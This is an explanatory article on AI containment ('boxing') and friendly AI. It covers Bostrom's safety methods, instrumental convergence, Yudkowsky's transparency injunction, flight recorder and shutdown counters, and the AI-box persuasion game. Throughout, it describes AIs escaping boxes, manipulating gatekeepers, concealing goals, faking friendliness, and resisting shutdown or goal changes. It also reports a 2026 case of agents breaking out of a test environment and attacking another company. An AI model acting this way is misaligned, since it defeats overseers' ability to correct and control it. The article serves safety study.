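# AI boxing and friendly AI: how containing an AI relates to giving it safe goals

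## What it means to box an AI and what it means to align one

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, means letting an AI system affect the outside world only through a few restricted channels. AI alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or people generally, intend, which shapes how it would use whatever access it has. Both are ways to prevent harm from AI, especially from a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, has argued since the early 2000s that boxing is a weak substitute for safe goals. The strength of that argument is still disputed.

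### A drug designer, sealed off and then connected

Suppose a company asks an AI to design a drug for a kidney disease. Its engineers first run the AI on a computer with no network connection. They load data about the disease and known molecules, and the AI can send out only a text file that describes a candidate molecule and how to make it. One chemist reads each file and decides whether anyone should act on it. The chemist is the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and can let it out. Months later the company, pleased with the designs, connects the same AI to an automated laboratory, where it can order chemicals, run reactions and read the results without waiting for anyone. This change removes most of the box but leaves the AI's goals as they were.

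The legal philosopher John Danaher divides an AI into sensors that take in information, a processor that works on it, and actuators through which the AI acts. He was summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on boxing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Boxing restricts the sensors and actuators. Physical containment removes robot arms and similar devices, and may require a metal cage around the hardware, because a computer can emit radio waves just by moving electrons around its circuits. Informational containment restricts the messages that pass in and out, at the extreme to typed questions with yes-or-no answers. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, name two challenges, which are keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out. Physical containment doesn't prevent persuasion, because someone still has to read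 what the AI produces.

Alignment concerns the AI's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes the problem roughly as making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want. An AI can "want" something in this sense without having feelings, as long as it steers towards some outcomes rather than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) points out that some authors apply "misaligned" to goals that people would find undesirable, and others to unintended behaviour that arises from a system's objectives. Misalignment also comes in degrees. In Thorstad's example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not a cause for worry.

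More serious cases can arise from ordinary engineering. The drug company wants patients to recover, but recovery is hard to measure during training, so the engineers reward the AI for molecules that bind tightly to a certain protein in simulation. A molecule can bind perfectly and still poison the liver. Researchers call this reward misspecification. In a related failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an AI does well in training but learns a goal that produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys; in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the same sort of error on a vast scale, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to test its compounds.

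Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI that reliably acts for the benefit of humans because its goals lead it to do so. Manners are irrelevant to the definition, so a charming chatbot might not be friendly. "Alignment", now the usual word, is broader, because an AI that faithfully served a poisoner would be aligned with its user but not friendly.

### Four combinations

Whether an AI is contained and whether it has safe goals are separate questions, so there are four possible cases for the drug designer.

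| | Safe goals | Unsafe goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Contained** | The chemist gets honest designs. The box slows the work and guards against a danger that is not there. | The AI can do harm only through its files or a flaw in the box. Safety depends on the walls and on the chemist's judgement. |
| **Not contained** | The AI runs its own experiments and patients benefit sooner. Only its goals keep people safe. | The AI can act on aims that conflict with human interests. Its own abilities, and whatever resistance people manage, set the limit on the damage. |

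The company can tell whether the AI is contained (the row) more easily than whether its goals are good (the column). Engineers can trace cables and log every file, though they may overlook a channel. Goals are harder to inspect, because advanced systems are difficult to interpret and, as Thorstad grants, a system with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them. Months of good molecules from the sealed computer are therefore consistent with both upper cells. An AI that cares about patients would produce them, and so might an AI that pleases the chemist only because that is the best available way to get something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns about agents that cooperate only because it serves their own goals. Such an agent would turn on people once its situation changed and it expected to do better without them. Connecting the laboratory is such a change, and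 if the AI's goals were bad all along, the company may find out only then.

### Bostrom's two classes of safety method

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts safety methods along much the same line. He begins with the principal–agent problem from economics. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot easily check how hard the agent looked, and the agent mainly wants the fee. The makers of a superintelligence face a version in which the agent is a machine, and Bostrom calls it the control problem. Capability control is his term for safety by limiting what an AI can do, and motivation selection is his term for safety by shaping what it wants. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, tabulate four methods in each class. The capability controls are:

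- Boxing, which restricts the AI's contact with the world, as the sealed computer does.
- Incentives, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals better than defiance.
- Stunting, which gives the AI slow hardware, little memory or poor data. The company might feed the drug designer nothing but peptide chemistry. Too much stunting leaves a useless program, and too little may fail, since a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from a narrow set of facts.
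- Tripwires, which shut the AI down when a monitor detects an attempt to breach the box, a sudden gain in ability, or a suspicious change in its internal processing.

Incentives are the least obvious of the four. Bostrom imagines an AI that values only reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that its makers created in advance and will destroy if the AI tries to seize them. One token gives the AI 99% of the utility it could ever have, and the next gives it 99% of what remains, so two tokens bring it to 99.99%. The AI then has little reason to gamble now for tokens in the distant future. If defying its makers carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating keeps that risk below 1%, an AI that maximises expected utility will cooperate. This works only while the AI trusts the people who hold the tokens. If it came to fear their mistakes, or their replacement by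 a new regime, it might take dangerous precautions. The method overlaps with motivation selection, as Danaher finds, because someone must first get the AI to value the tokens.

Motivation selection includes direct specification, which means programming rules or values into the AI, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), from the same series, Danaher gives an example of how this goes wrong: a robot ordered never to let a human come to harm might put everyone into an artificial coma. Domesticity means giving the AI modest goals and a narrow scope of action. Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out the right values, such as asking what people would have wanted after long and careful thought. Augmentation means starting with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and raising its intelligence.

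An oracle, a boxed AI that people use only to answer questions, belongs partly to each class. Its makers restrict its channels, which is boxing, and they try to give it no aim beyond correct answers, which is domesticity. The drug designer on its sealed computer is close to being an oracle. Danaher notes that even this harmless-sounding aim could give an AI a use for vast resources, because more resources can make its answers more certain.

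Bostrom insists that developers put their safety methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent. A hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks, would leave almost no time to add them later. He treats capability control as a supplement to motivation selection. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, offers one reason, which is that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and a less careful developer may meanwhile build one without them. The guide allows that this may be too pessimistic, since an AI under such controls might still help people reach a more stable situation.

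### Why an AI might have a reason to leave its box

The worry that the drug designer would leave, even though nobody gave it a dislike of confinement, rests on instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis is that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had earlier described similar "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

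Suppose the drug designer's goal is to find the molecule that binds best. More computing power would let it search more molecules, and a laboratory would let it find out which of its simulations were wrong. If the company switches it off or retrains it to work on vaccines, the search ends. These are all reasons for it to escape the company's control, and none of them involves resentment or a love of freedom. It would have nearly the same reasons if its goal were to calculate the decimals of pi, one of Bostrom's examples. Modest goals may not help either. Bostrom observes that an agent with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it lost nothing by doing so and had nothing better to do.

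Tarsney states the idea mathematically. An agent's utility function gives every final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Roughly, an aim is convergent if an agent with a randomly drawn utility function would more likely than not pursue it, where the draw favours no outcome over any other. In a toy case built on these definitions, an AI can bring about only outcome A inside the box and A, B or C outside it. Ties aside, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of ranking highest for the AI. So the AI does better outside for two-thirds of possible goals, and no worse for the rest. With ten outcomes available outside, it does better there for nine-tenths of possible goals.

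The toy case assumes that leaving has no downside and is certain to succeed, and tripwires are meant to change both. It also assumes random goals, whereas developers train their systems towards particular ones. Tarsney cautiously concludes that the claim that power is a convergent aim has some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so it is a better guide to a boxed superintelligence than to a drug-design program of ordinary ability.

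All of this depends on the AI being goal-directed, meaning that it has beliefs about the world and chooses actions by the effects it expects them to have there. A program that only estimates how tightly a molecule binds has no goal that escaping would serve. Tarsney remarks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not particularly agentic on their own. They can become the core of an agentic system when a user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and reports back. The drug company did much the same when it connected the laboratory.

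Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but it does not follow that an agent with those goals will seek it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet they do not rob banks whenever they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and the welfare of others. Similarly, the drug designer might not leave the box even if leaving would serve its goal. An AI that seeks some power also might not seek enough to disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show that it would. When Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model refused to give anyone tumours and offered sound moral reasons.

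One reply in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do over a long task. In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the next month that the agents had worked hard for better internet access because it might be generally useful, rather than because they had a specific plan for it. So convergent aims do appear in at least some systems. But these agents sought better tools for their tasks, which is very different from seeking control over humanity, so Thorstad's doubt about the larger claim remains. His bank example also shows why so much of this debate is about goals, since most people would not take the money even if the vault were open.

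### From Vinge's doubt to working agents

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could use their results safely. Vinge thought that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He compared a physically confined AI to a person locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. The argument assumes only that the AI thinks faster than people, but it also assumes that the AI wants to leave, as a human prisoner would and an AI might not. Vinge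 also doubted that rules built into the machine's mind would work, because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would then favour more dangerous models.

Yudkowsky made safe goals a research programme with *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and in 2002 he played a boxed AI in role-plays that tested whether a gatekeeper would refuse to let it out. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed confinement in 2010, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated it as a security problem in 2012. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. Bostrom's 2014 book brought the methods together. The boxed AI in all these works was hypothetical. Containment became a practical question once developers had built language models into agents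 that could carry out long tasks with real tools. In 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

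## Where containment stood in Yudkowsky's Creating Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described how to build an AI whose goals would stay good while it rewrote its own code. The Singularity Institute, his non-profit employer, published the text in June 2001, the year before he first played the role of a boxed AI against a gatekeeper. The text runs to more than 200 pages, but he wrote little about boxes. His main argument is that people have already lost once an AI stops wanting to be friendly, so designers should work on its goals and get the AI to help with the safeguards.

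Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which can make itself more intelligent by reading and changing its own source code. A friendly seed AI has a single final goal, friendliness, and values everything else as a means to it. If the company built its drug designer this way, the AI would look for molecules because it expected them to help people, and it would stop valuing a molecule if it learned that the molecule was poisonous. It would also value its own intelligence as a means to friendliness.

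### Designing for the heaviest load

Yudkowsky asks AI designers to be conservative in the way an engineer is, rather than the way a forecaster is. For a toll bridge, a conservative income forecast assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay, while a conservative engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, he wants AI designers to prepare for a hard takeoff, for an AI with its own nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), and for a first version in which one unrecoverable error is fatal. They should also assume that an AI would probably succeed in hiding unfriendly thoughts if it tried. A careful forecaster, by contrast, might expect AI to improve slowly, need human cooperation, and be easy to unplug.

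These assumptions lead Yudkowsky to reject any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it might work well at first but would fail utterly later. He also calls it conservative to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain the AI. This is a condition the design must withstand, not a prediction, and he does not show here that every box fails. He requires the AI's goals to keep people safe even if every box does fail.

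Yudkowsky defends designing for a very powerful AI by comparing stakes. An AI that controls a city's traffic holds the lives of a few million people, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions. By strict arithmetic, he reckons, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI should count for as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. (With six billion people alive, 0.1% of them is six million.) He doesn't hold to strict arithmetic, but he accepts that designers should weigh the stakes as well as the likelihood. In any case, he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so he didn't regard the powerful AI as a remote possibility.

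Yudkowsky admits that designers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. This is the weak point of the bridge comparison when it is applied to containment. Engineers know how to build a bridge that carries trucks. If they didn't, they would post a weight limit, and the sign would be useful even though the bridge should have been stronger. Likewise, the value of a box depends on how close designers can come to giving an AI goals that make the box unnecessary. In 2001 Yudkowsky was hopeful about this, and advised designers not to give up too soon, since the extra safety might be easier to achieve than they expected.

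Yudkowsky makes his bluntest remark about boxes much later in the book. He writes that an unfriendly superhuman AI "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even in a locked basement with no internet access and only a VT100, an old text-only terminal. If the AI is on the internet, he considers the total loss definite. He doesn't explain how the AI in the basement would do its damage. He treats the consequences of failure as a separate subject and asks the reader to accept the claim for the moment. He concludes that programmers must finish any work on friendliness before the AI becomes superhuman.

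### Why restraints come too late

Yudkowsky uses the term "adversarial attitude" for the habit of treating an AI as a hostile person who must be restrained. He traces this habit to human evolution and, in part, to films. Human ancestors lived in tribes where status decided who got food and mates, so humans evolved to resent exploitation and to try to replace the chief. An AI has no such history, and he argues that an instinct as complicated as rebellion does not appear in source code by accident. People who prepare for a resentful slave are guarding against an unlikely failure, and they may neglect more likely ones, such as a design error that gives the AI a goal nobody intended.

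This doesn't make a faulty AI harmless. Yudkowsky wrote about what he called convergent subgoals seven years before Omohundro's paper on basic drives. One of these subgoals is to turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware. He gives this as the primary reason to make sure that the first superintelligence is friendly.

Yudkowsky writes in Creating Friendly AI, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and repeats the point almost word for word in two other places. He objects that layers of safeguards deal with events that would happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. In the book's list of common questions, he answers the question of how to keep a self-modifying AI from changing its goals by saying that you don't. He argues that Gandhi could have chosen evil but didn't, because he cared about people and could see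 that it would hurt them, and that a friendly AI with full access to its own goals would keep them friendly for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also argues that a seed AI would remove restraints programmed into it if its goals didn't support them. Suppose programmers give the AI a fast method for sorting lists, and someone later swaps in a slow one. The AI will switch back when it notices, or reinvent the fast method if it has lost all memory of it, because it keeps whatever serves its goals. Now suppose the company adds a rule that the drug designer must never ask for more computing power, and nothing in the AI's goals supports the rule. The AI will treat the rule like the slow sorting method, as a fault to fix during ordinary maintenance.

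The programmers could add an inhibition to protect the rule. They would then need to protect the inhibition, and to stop the AI each time it approached the subject by a new route. In the end they would prefer a stupid AI, because every new ability would threaten their restraints. Yudkowsky calls this the Adversarial Swamp. He grants in a footnote that the programmers need not add layers of restraints forever, since a second-level inhibition can protect itself. But they may still have an unlimited number of routes to block.

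The Swamp is an argument about rules in an AI's code, whereas a box consists mostly of restraints outside the code. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a paper on risk analysis, separates restraints built into an AI system from restraints in the world around it. A seed AI can delete a rule by editing the code that holds it, but it can't plug in a disconnected cable that way. So the Swamp gives no reason to think that the drug company's sealed computer would fail. Yudkowsky's case against relying on that computer rests on the basement remark and the conservative assumption, and he argues for neither at length. Part of the Swamp does apply to boxes, though, because a company that depends entirely on containment also has reason to fear every improvement in the AI it contains.

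In one passage Yudkowsky considers running a hostile AI on purpose. He wants a friendly AI to test its own character by working out what it would do with false information, deliberate errors in its code, or an instinct to kill. The obvious method is to run an altered copy in a sandbox, a restricted software environment, but he thinks this would put only "one small barrier" in the way of the copy's escape, which is too little to rely on. He would rather have the original AI watch every thought of its altered self so that it could quickly spot a plan to break out, though he isn't quite sure how to solve the problem.

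### Unity of will

Yudkowsky argues that giving up the adversarial attitude need not leave people defenceless, because a friendly AI should agree with its programmers about the need for safeguards. He calls this agreement "unity of will" and says it occurs when neither side's judgement depends on who is speaking. Human advice often does depend on the speaker. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", she takes it as advice to look out for Sally Smith. But two people assessing a stranger's trustworthiness can expect to reach much the same answer.

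Yudkowsky wants a young friendly AI to judge itself as it would judge another AI of similar design. It would report that the other AI was new and untested, and that safeguards looked like a good idea. It should report the same when it examines its own source code. He expects young AIs to be less trustworthy than people because they will lack the long-tested design of the human mind, so the AI would be right to reach this conclusion about itself.

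Such an AI could accept a safeguard that got in its way. Yudkowsky reasons that a safeguard is worth having if it slightly hampers a friendly AI and greatly hampers an unfriendly one, as long as the chance of an unfriendly one is significant. Let p be the chance that the AI's goals fail, c the loss the safeguard causes if they don't, and b the loss it prevents if they do. The AI should accept the safeguard when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. If b is a thousand times c, the AI should accept it at any chance of failure above 1 in 1,001.

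The agreement depends on the AI having no bias in its own favour. Yudkowsky argues that selfishness is a product of evolution, and that an artificial mind is about as likely to favour a tadpole in a puddle as to favour itself. He concedes, though, that a malfunction may be more likely to centre on something inside the AI than on a tadpole. The argument is also weaker for language models, which learn from human writing and might pick up human self-regard from it.

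The AI must also take its programmers' word for things that it can't yet judge, and Yudkowsky uses probability theory to show how it could. Suppose the AI assigns a 10% probability to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to affirm the idea 90% of the time if it is true and 0.01% of the time if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers affirm the idea in 9,000 where it is true and 9 where it is false. Their affirmation therefore raises the AI's confidence from 10% to 9,000/9,009, or about 99.9%.

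The AI's confidence in this calculation depends almost entirely on the 0.01% rate at which it expects programmers to affirm false ideas. If it expected a rate of 10%, the 9 worlds would become 9,000 and its confidence would reach only 50%. Likewise, how much the AI believed a programmer who said it needs safeguards would depend on how reliable it thought programmers were. Yudkowsky therefore insists that programmers be honest with the AI. He also acknowledges that this reasoning is circular, since the AI's trust in the programmers rests partly on what they have told it. The AI can test their reliability, but if it already had some reason to think their statements worthless, they might be unable to reassure it.

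Even an AI that believes the facts its programmers give it might refuse to let them change its goals. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests, the AI replies that changing its goal would lead to fewer copies. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI treat its goals as its best guess about what friendliness is, so that it takes a protest as evidence that the guess is wrong. A better AI of this kind would check before acting, because a ten-second delay does little harm and a mistake might destroy the American Midwest.

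### The transparency injunction

A cooperative safeguard is a safety measure that the AI's own goals give it reason to keep. Yudkowsky works through one example in detail, the transparency injunction: "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." A seed AI could delete a bare rule like this, so he spells out what the AI would have to understand to have its own reason to keep it.

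The AI would have to understand how its programmers correct it. They see traces of its internal activity on their screens and use them to work out what it takes friendliness to be. They then compare this with their own better understanding and make changes that bring the AI closer to it. Because the AI wants to be friendly, it wants this process to succeed. Hiding something would break the process, and Yudkowsky compares this to the AI shooting itself in the foot.

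Hiding would be the friendly thing to do if the programmers were badly mistaken and about to ruin a good AI. Yudkowsky still wants the injunction to have no exceptions. He calls it an ethical injunction, a rule that an agent should never break because a decision to break it is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that in 20 out of 1,000 possible futures the drug-designing AI comes to believe that it should hide something from the company. In 18 of them its goals have failed, and in 2 the company really is about to make a terrible change. The AI's reasons might look the same to it in all 20.

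A safeguard that prevented all hiding would therefore do good in 18 cases and harm in 2, so today's friendly AI should want it. A safeguard that stopped only the hiding its future self thought unjustified should be much less useful to the AI, because the future self would think hiding was justified in all 20 cases. Yudkowsky believes that failed goals are more likely and more dangerous than disastrous programmers. By the same reasoning, an AI with good grounds to believe the opposite should keep its secrets.

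Yudkowsky sees a practical advantage in giving the AI the reasons as well as the rule. A filter that looks for known forms of concealment will miss new ones. An AI that understands the rule's purpose can work out that it shouldn't disable the programmers' controls or present data misleadingly. He expects its grasp of the rule to improve as its intelligence does.

Because of this injunction, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI and its programmers build a subsystem that writes a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't alter, so that the record will contain any intention to hide something before the hiding starts. He calls this a "poor man's flight recorder" and says it works only if the intention shows up at the level of thought the subsystem records, a person can recognise it with tools they can trust, and the AI hasn't had time to disguise it first.

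The full flight recorder would log every input to the AI with its exact timing. The AI would run on hardware that always behaves the same way given the same inputs, so investigators could reconstruct its state at any moment in its life. An AI with something to hide would have to defeat both the inspection tools of its own day and any better ones invented later. But a complete check of a three-year-old AI might take three years, and people would have to develop the inspection tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky thought the recorder was worth building for a very well-funded project, though he expected it to reduce people's anxiety far more than the actual risk.

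### Controlled ascent

How fast an AI can improve itself depends on its hardware and its skill at rewriting code. Neither depends on how much friendliness the programmers have built in, so the AI might become capable of a hard takeoff before it is friendly enough. Yudkowsky suggests asking it to wait while the programmers catch up, and he calls this delay a controlled ascent.

The mechanism is a counter that records how many improvements the AI has made to itself since the programmers last confirmed that they had looked it over. Suppose the drug designer makes 1,000 improvements to itself on a normal day, and the programmers press a button every evening to confirm that they have checked it. Yudkowsky recommends three thresholds for an AI that is fairly young but can already understand a request to slow down.

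| Unchecked improvements | What happens | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | The AI stops improving itself and calls the programmers. | A subgoal of the AI |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down. | A subgoal of the AI |
| 51,050 | The system saves the AI's state and shuts it down. | Emergency code that doesn't depend on the AI's goals |

In ordinary use, the improvement count never gets far past 1,000. If the whole team takes a two-week holiday, it reaches 14,000. If the AI suddenly speeds up to 10,000 improvements an hour, the count reaches 50,000 in five hours, the next threshold of 51,000 six minutes later, and the last threshold 18 seconds after that. The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for automatic learning that may continue for a while after the AI has decided to stop. Yudkowsky wants the system to check the counter after every improvement, because a fast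 machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

The subgoals work because the AI understands that it wanted to improve in order to do more good. The programmers tell it that growth serves that purpose only while their guidance keeps pace, and that too much growth without guidance could produce an unfriendly AI. In Yudkowsky's illustrative figures, the value the AI places on further growth drops from +1,000 to −100 at the first threshold and to −10,000 at the second. It still values the improvements it has already made, so it doesn't try to undo them.

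The emergency code is what Bostrom later called a tripwire. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* defines containment broadly enough to include limits on takeoff of this kind. Yudkowsky recommends a programmed shutdown for every self-improving system, however primitive, because it gives most of the benefit for little of the effort. He contrasts this with Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules. When Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. The Manhattan Project physicists had at least calculated the risk that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, which they reportedly put at three in a million.

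Yudkowsky nevertheless calls the programmed version a makeshift. The AI has no reason of its own to keep the code and might innocently remove it as a bug. A cleverer AI might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and see this as a problem to fix. The counter also misses a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements, and it does nothing about an AI that becomes generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. Yudkowsky concludes that past a certain level of ability, only a safeguard that makes sense within the AI's own goals will last.

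Yudkowsky suggests leaving the shutdown at 51,050 undocumented because it works better if the AI doesn't know about it, but he has also asked programmers to be open with the AI and to avoid imposing things on it. He tries to reconcile the two by requiring that the programmers be able to justify the code afterwards to an AI that discovers it. This is a weaker kind of consent than he asks for elsewhere, since the AI would have to agree after the fact that its younger self was unreliable enough to need a backup, or at least that the programmers had made an honest mistake.

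These safeguards are also temporary. Yudkowsky expects that a rapidly improving AI will eventually be able to predict anything its programmers might tell it, and from then on their guidance adds no information. He can also imagine a superintelligence being right to hide things from people. But an AI that decides it has outgrown the transparency injunction might be malfunctioning. He would therefore let it drop the rule only once it has superhuman intelligence and a healthy margin for error, after which people can rely only on the AI's goals.

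### Consent before the failure

A safeguard that needs the AI's consent seems to protect people least when the AI's goals have gone wrong. The drug designer, for example, would then no longer have a reason to consent. Yudkowsky recognizes this problem. He expects that a mature AI whose goals had failed would probably hide the change by pretending to be friendly until it reached superintelligence. He also concedes that such an AI wouldn't care about ethical injunctions, and that an AI friendly enough to follow one may well not need it.

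Yudkowsky proposes that the programmers and the AI set up the safeguard before the failure. The AI consents while its goals are still good, and helps design a safeguard that a later, worse version of itself can't defeat. Similarly, someone who expects to get drunk may give a friend the car keys at the start of the evening, and the friend doesn't need permission again to keep them later.

The arrangement works only if the keys stay out of the AI's reach. When the safeguard matters, it has to hold against an AI that wants to remove it, so it is then a forcible constraint like any other. Yudkowsky tells designers to assume that no such constraint will hold, so his safeguards make sense only while the AI is too weak to defeat them in practice. They can catch an early failure but can do little about a superintelligence that has already gone wrong.

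People whose AI never had good goals are harder to help, because the AI has no earlier, sincere self to give consent. Like Bostrom's agent that cooperates for its own ends, it might help build the recorder while looking for gaps. The best protection Yudkowsky offers is to start recording with the first version that can change its own code, before it has learned to hide anything. People would still have to recognise a bad goal in the records of an immature and very alien mind.

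The same reasoning could support a box. A young friendly AI that knew it was untested would have the same reason to accept a sealed computer as to accept a flight recorder, as long as delaying its work did less harm than the seal might prevent. The drug designer could then be both friendly and willingly contained.

### What Yudkowsky disowned in 2008

In a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls looking back in late 2002 at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done if anyone had built them. He is almost as hard on his 2001 self, who had noticed the problem of friendly AI but still hadn't told himself to stop. He thinks he was reluctant partly because AI researchers lose status when they admit they aren't ready to write code. He also hadn't felt that failure could really happen, and he compares himself to a teenager who doesn't bother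 with a seat belt.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky disowns his earlier willingness to proceed without full knowledge. He had argued carefully for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but came to believe that this risk would have killed him. He also stopped taking comfort from comparisons with rival projects, because even the best one available can be fatal. He concludes that, given how little he knew then, he could have been saved only by refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe.

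Yudkowsky doesn't mention *Creating Friendly AI* by name in the post or reject unity of will, the transparency injunction or controlled ascent. But some of what he wrote in 2001 is hard to reconcile with the new rule. He had allowed that people might release a friendly AI before making it as safe as possible, if the extra risk was small compared with the risk of catastrophe from war or someone else's unfriendly AI while they waited. By 2008 he thought that an AI could pass a test like that and still kill everyone. He had also recommended the improvements counter because, together with some basic work on the AI's goals, it gave even a primitive AI a nonzero chance of getting through a hard takeoff safely. By his later standard, a nonzero chance is no reason to switch an AI on, though it is still a reason to fit the counter to an AI that someone else will switch on anyway.

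## The AI-box experiments and what they can show

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky did not explain how an unfriendly AI in a basement could harm anyone through a text-only terminal. A year later, in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) gave one answer, which was that the AI would persuade the person at the terminal to let it out. He presented this as an argument between two people. One wants to seal the AI in hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a person, but that a "transhuman" AI, one beyond human ability, would talk its way out however good the hardware, because "Humans are not secure."

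Both sides agree that the drug company's chemist can type "no" whatever appears on the screen, but they disagree about whether the chemist would keep wanting to. Yudkowsky thought that a mind faster and better than the chemist's could probably change that through text alone. Supporters of boxing often told him that they couldn't imagine any words that would sway them once they had decided. He didn't find this very reassuring, because a better mind might search further and find an argument they had missed.

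Yudkowsky proposed to settle the matter with a game in which he would play the AI. If a human player could get a determined gatekeeper to open the box, a superhuman AI presumably could too. Colin Hales, a member of the mailing list, suggested that an AI able to understand its gatekeeper that well would never be in the box in the first place. In a reply of 7 July 2002, Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to go on proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory. He thought a clear demonstration that people can't keep the AI in would make such proposals moot.

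### The rules and the reasons for them

The two players meet in a private chat channel and talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Before the 2002 games, the players agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game. He said he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games, and wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

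The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money, make real threats or get anyone else to do so, but it can make promises and threats within the story. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. Yudkowsky wanted these limits because the claim in dispute was that an AI could take over a human mind through text, and a bribe or a loophole would not test it. The limits also exclude a real danger, since a boxed AI is useful only if people can use its output, and that output could help it escape.

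The gatekeeper has to take part in the conversation. They can't listen to classical music for two hours instead, or arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed as soon as the AI argues for its freedom. Otherwise, they may resist by using logic or illogic, flatly refusing, or dropping out of character. These rules fit the supporters' claim that no conversation could change their minds, because the gatekeeper has to talk with the AI but needn't be fair or reasonable.

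The protocol also gives the gatekeeper the power and the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky acknowledges that under lax security a real AI might have more success persuading a night janitor who has a cellphone, but he wanted to test someone entitled to decide. For the same reason, there is only one gatekeeper, who can't consult friends or require the AI to address an imaginary committee.

The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both players treat it as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player describes what the inspection finds, because the protocol assumes an AI that can rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. Without this rule, a gatekeeper could stall by making demands no human player could meet. The rule helps the AI player less than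 it may seem to, since the gatekeeper can accept that the cure works and still refuse to release the AI.

The AI player is also allowed to lie and to use persuasion that people would normally consider unethical. This rule reproduces the uncertainty of a real gatekeeper, who would have no way of knowing whether an AI was honest. If the players disagree about the rules, the gatekeeper has the final say.

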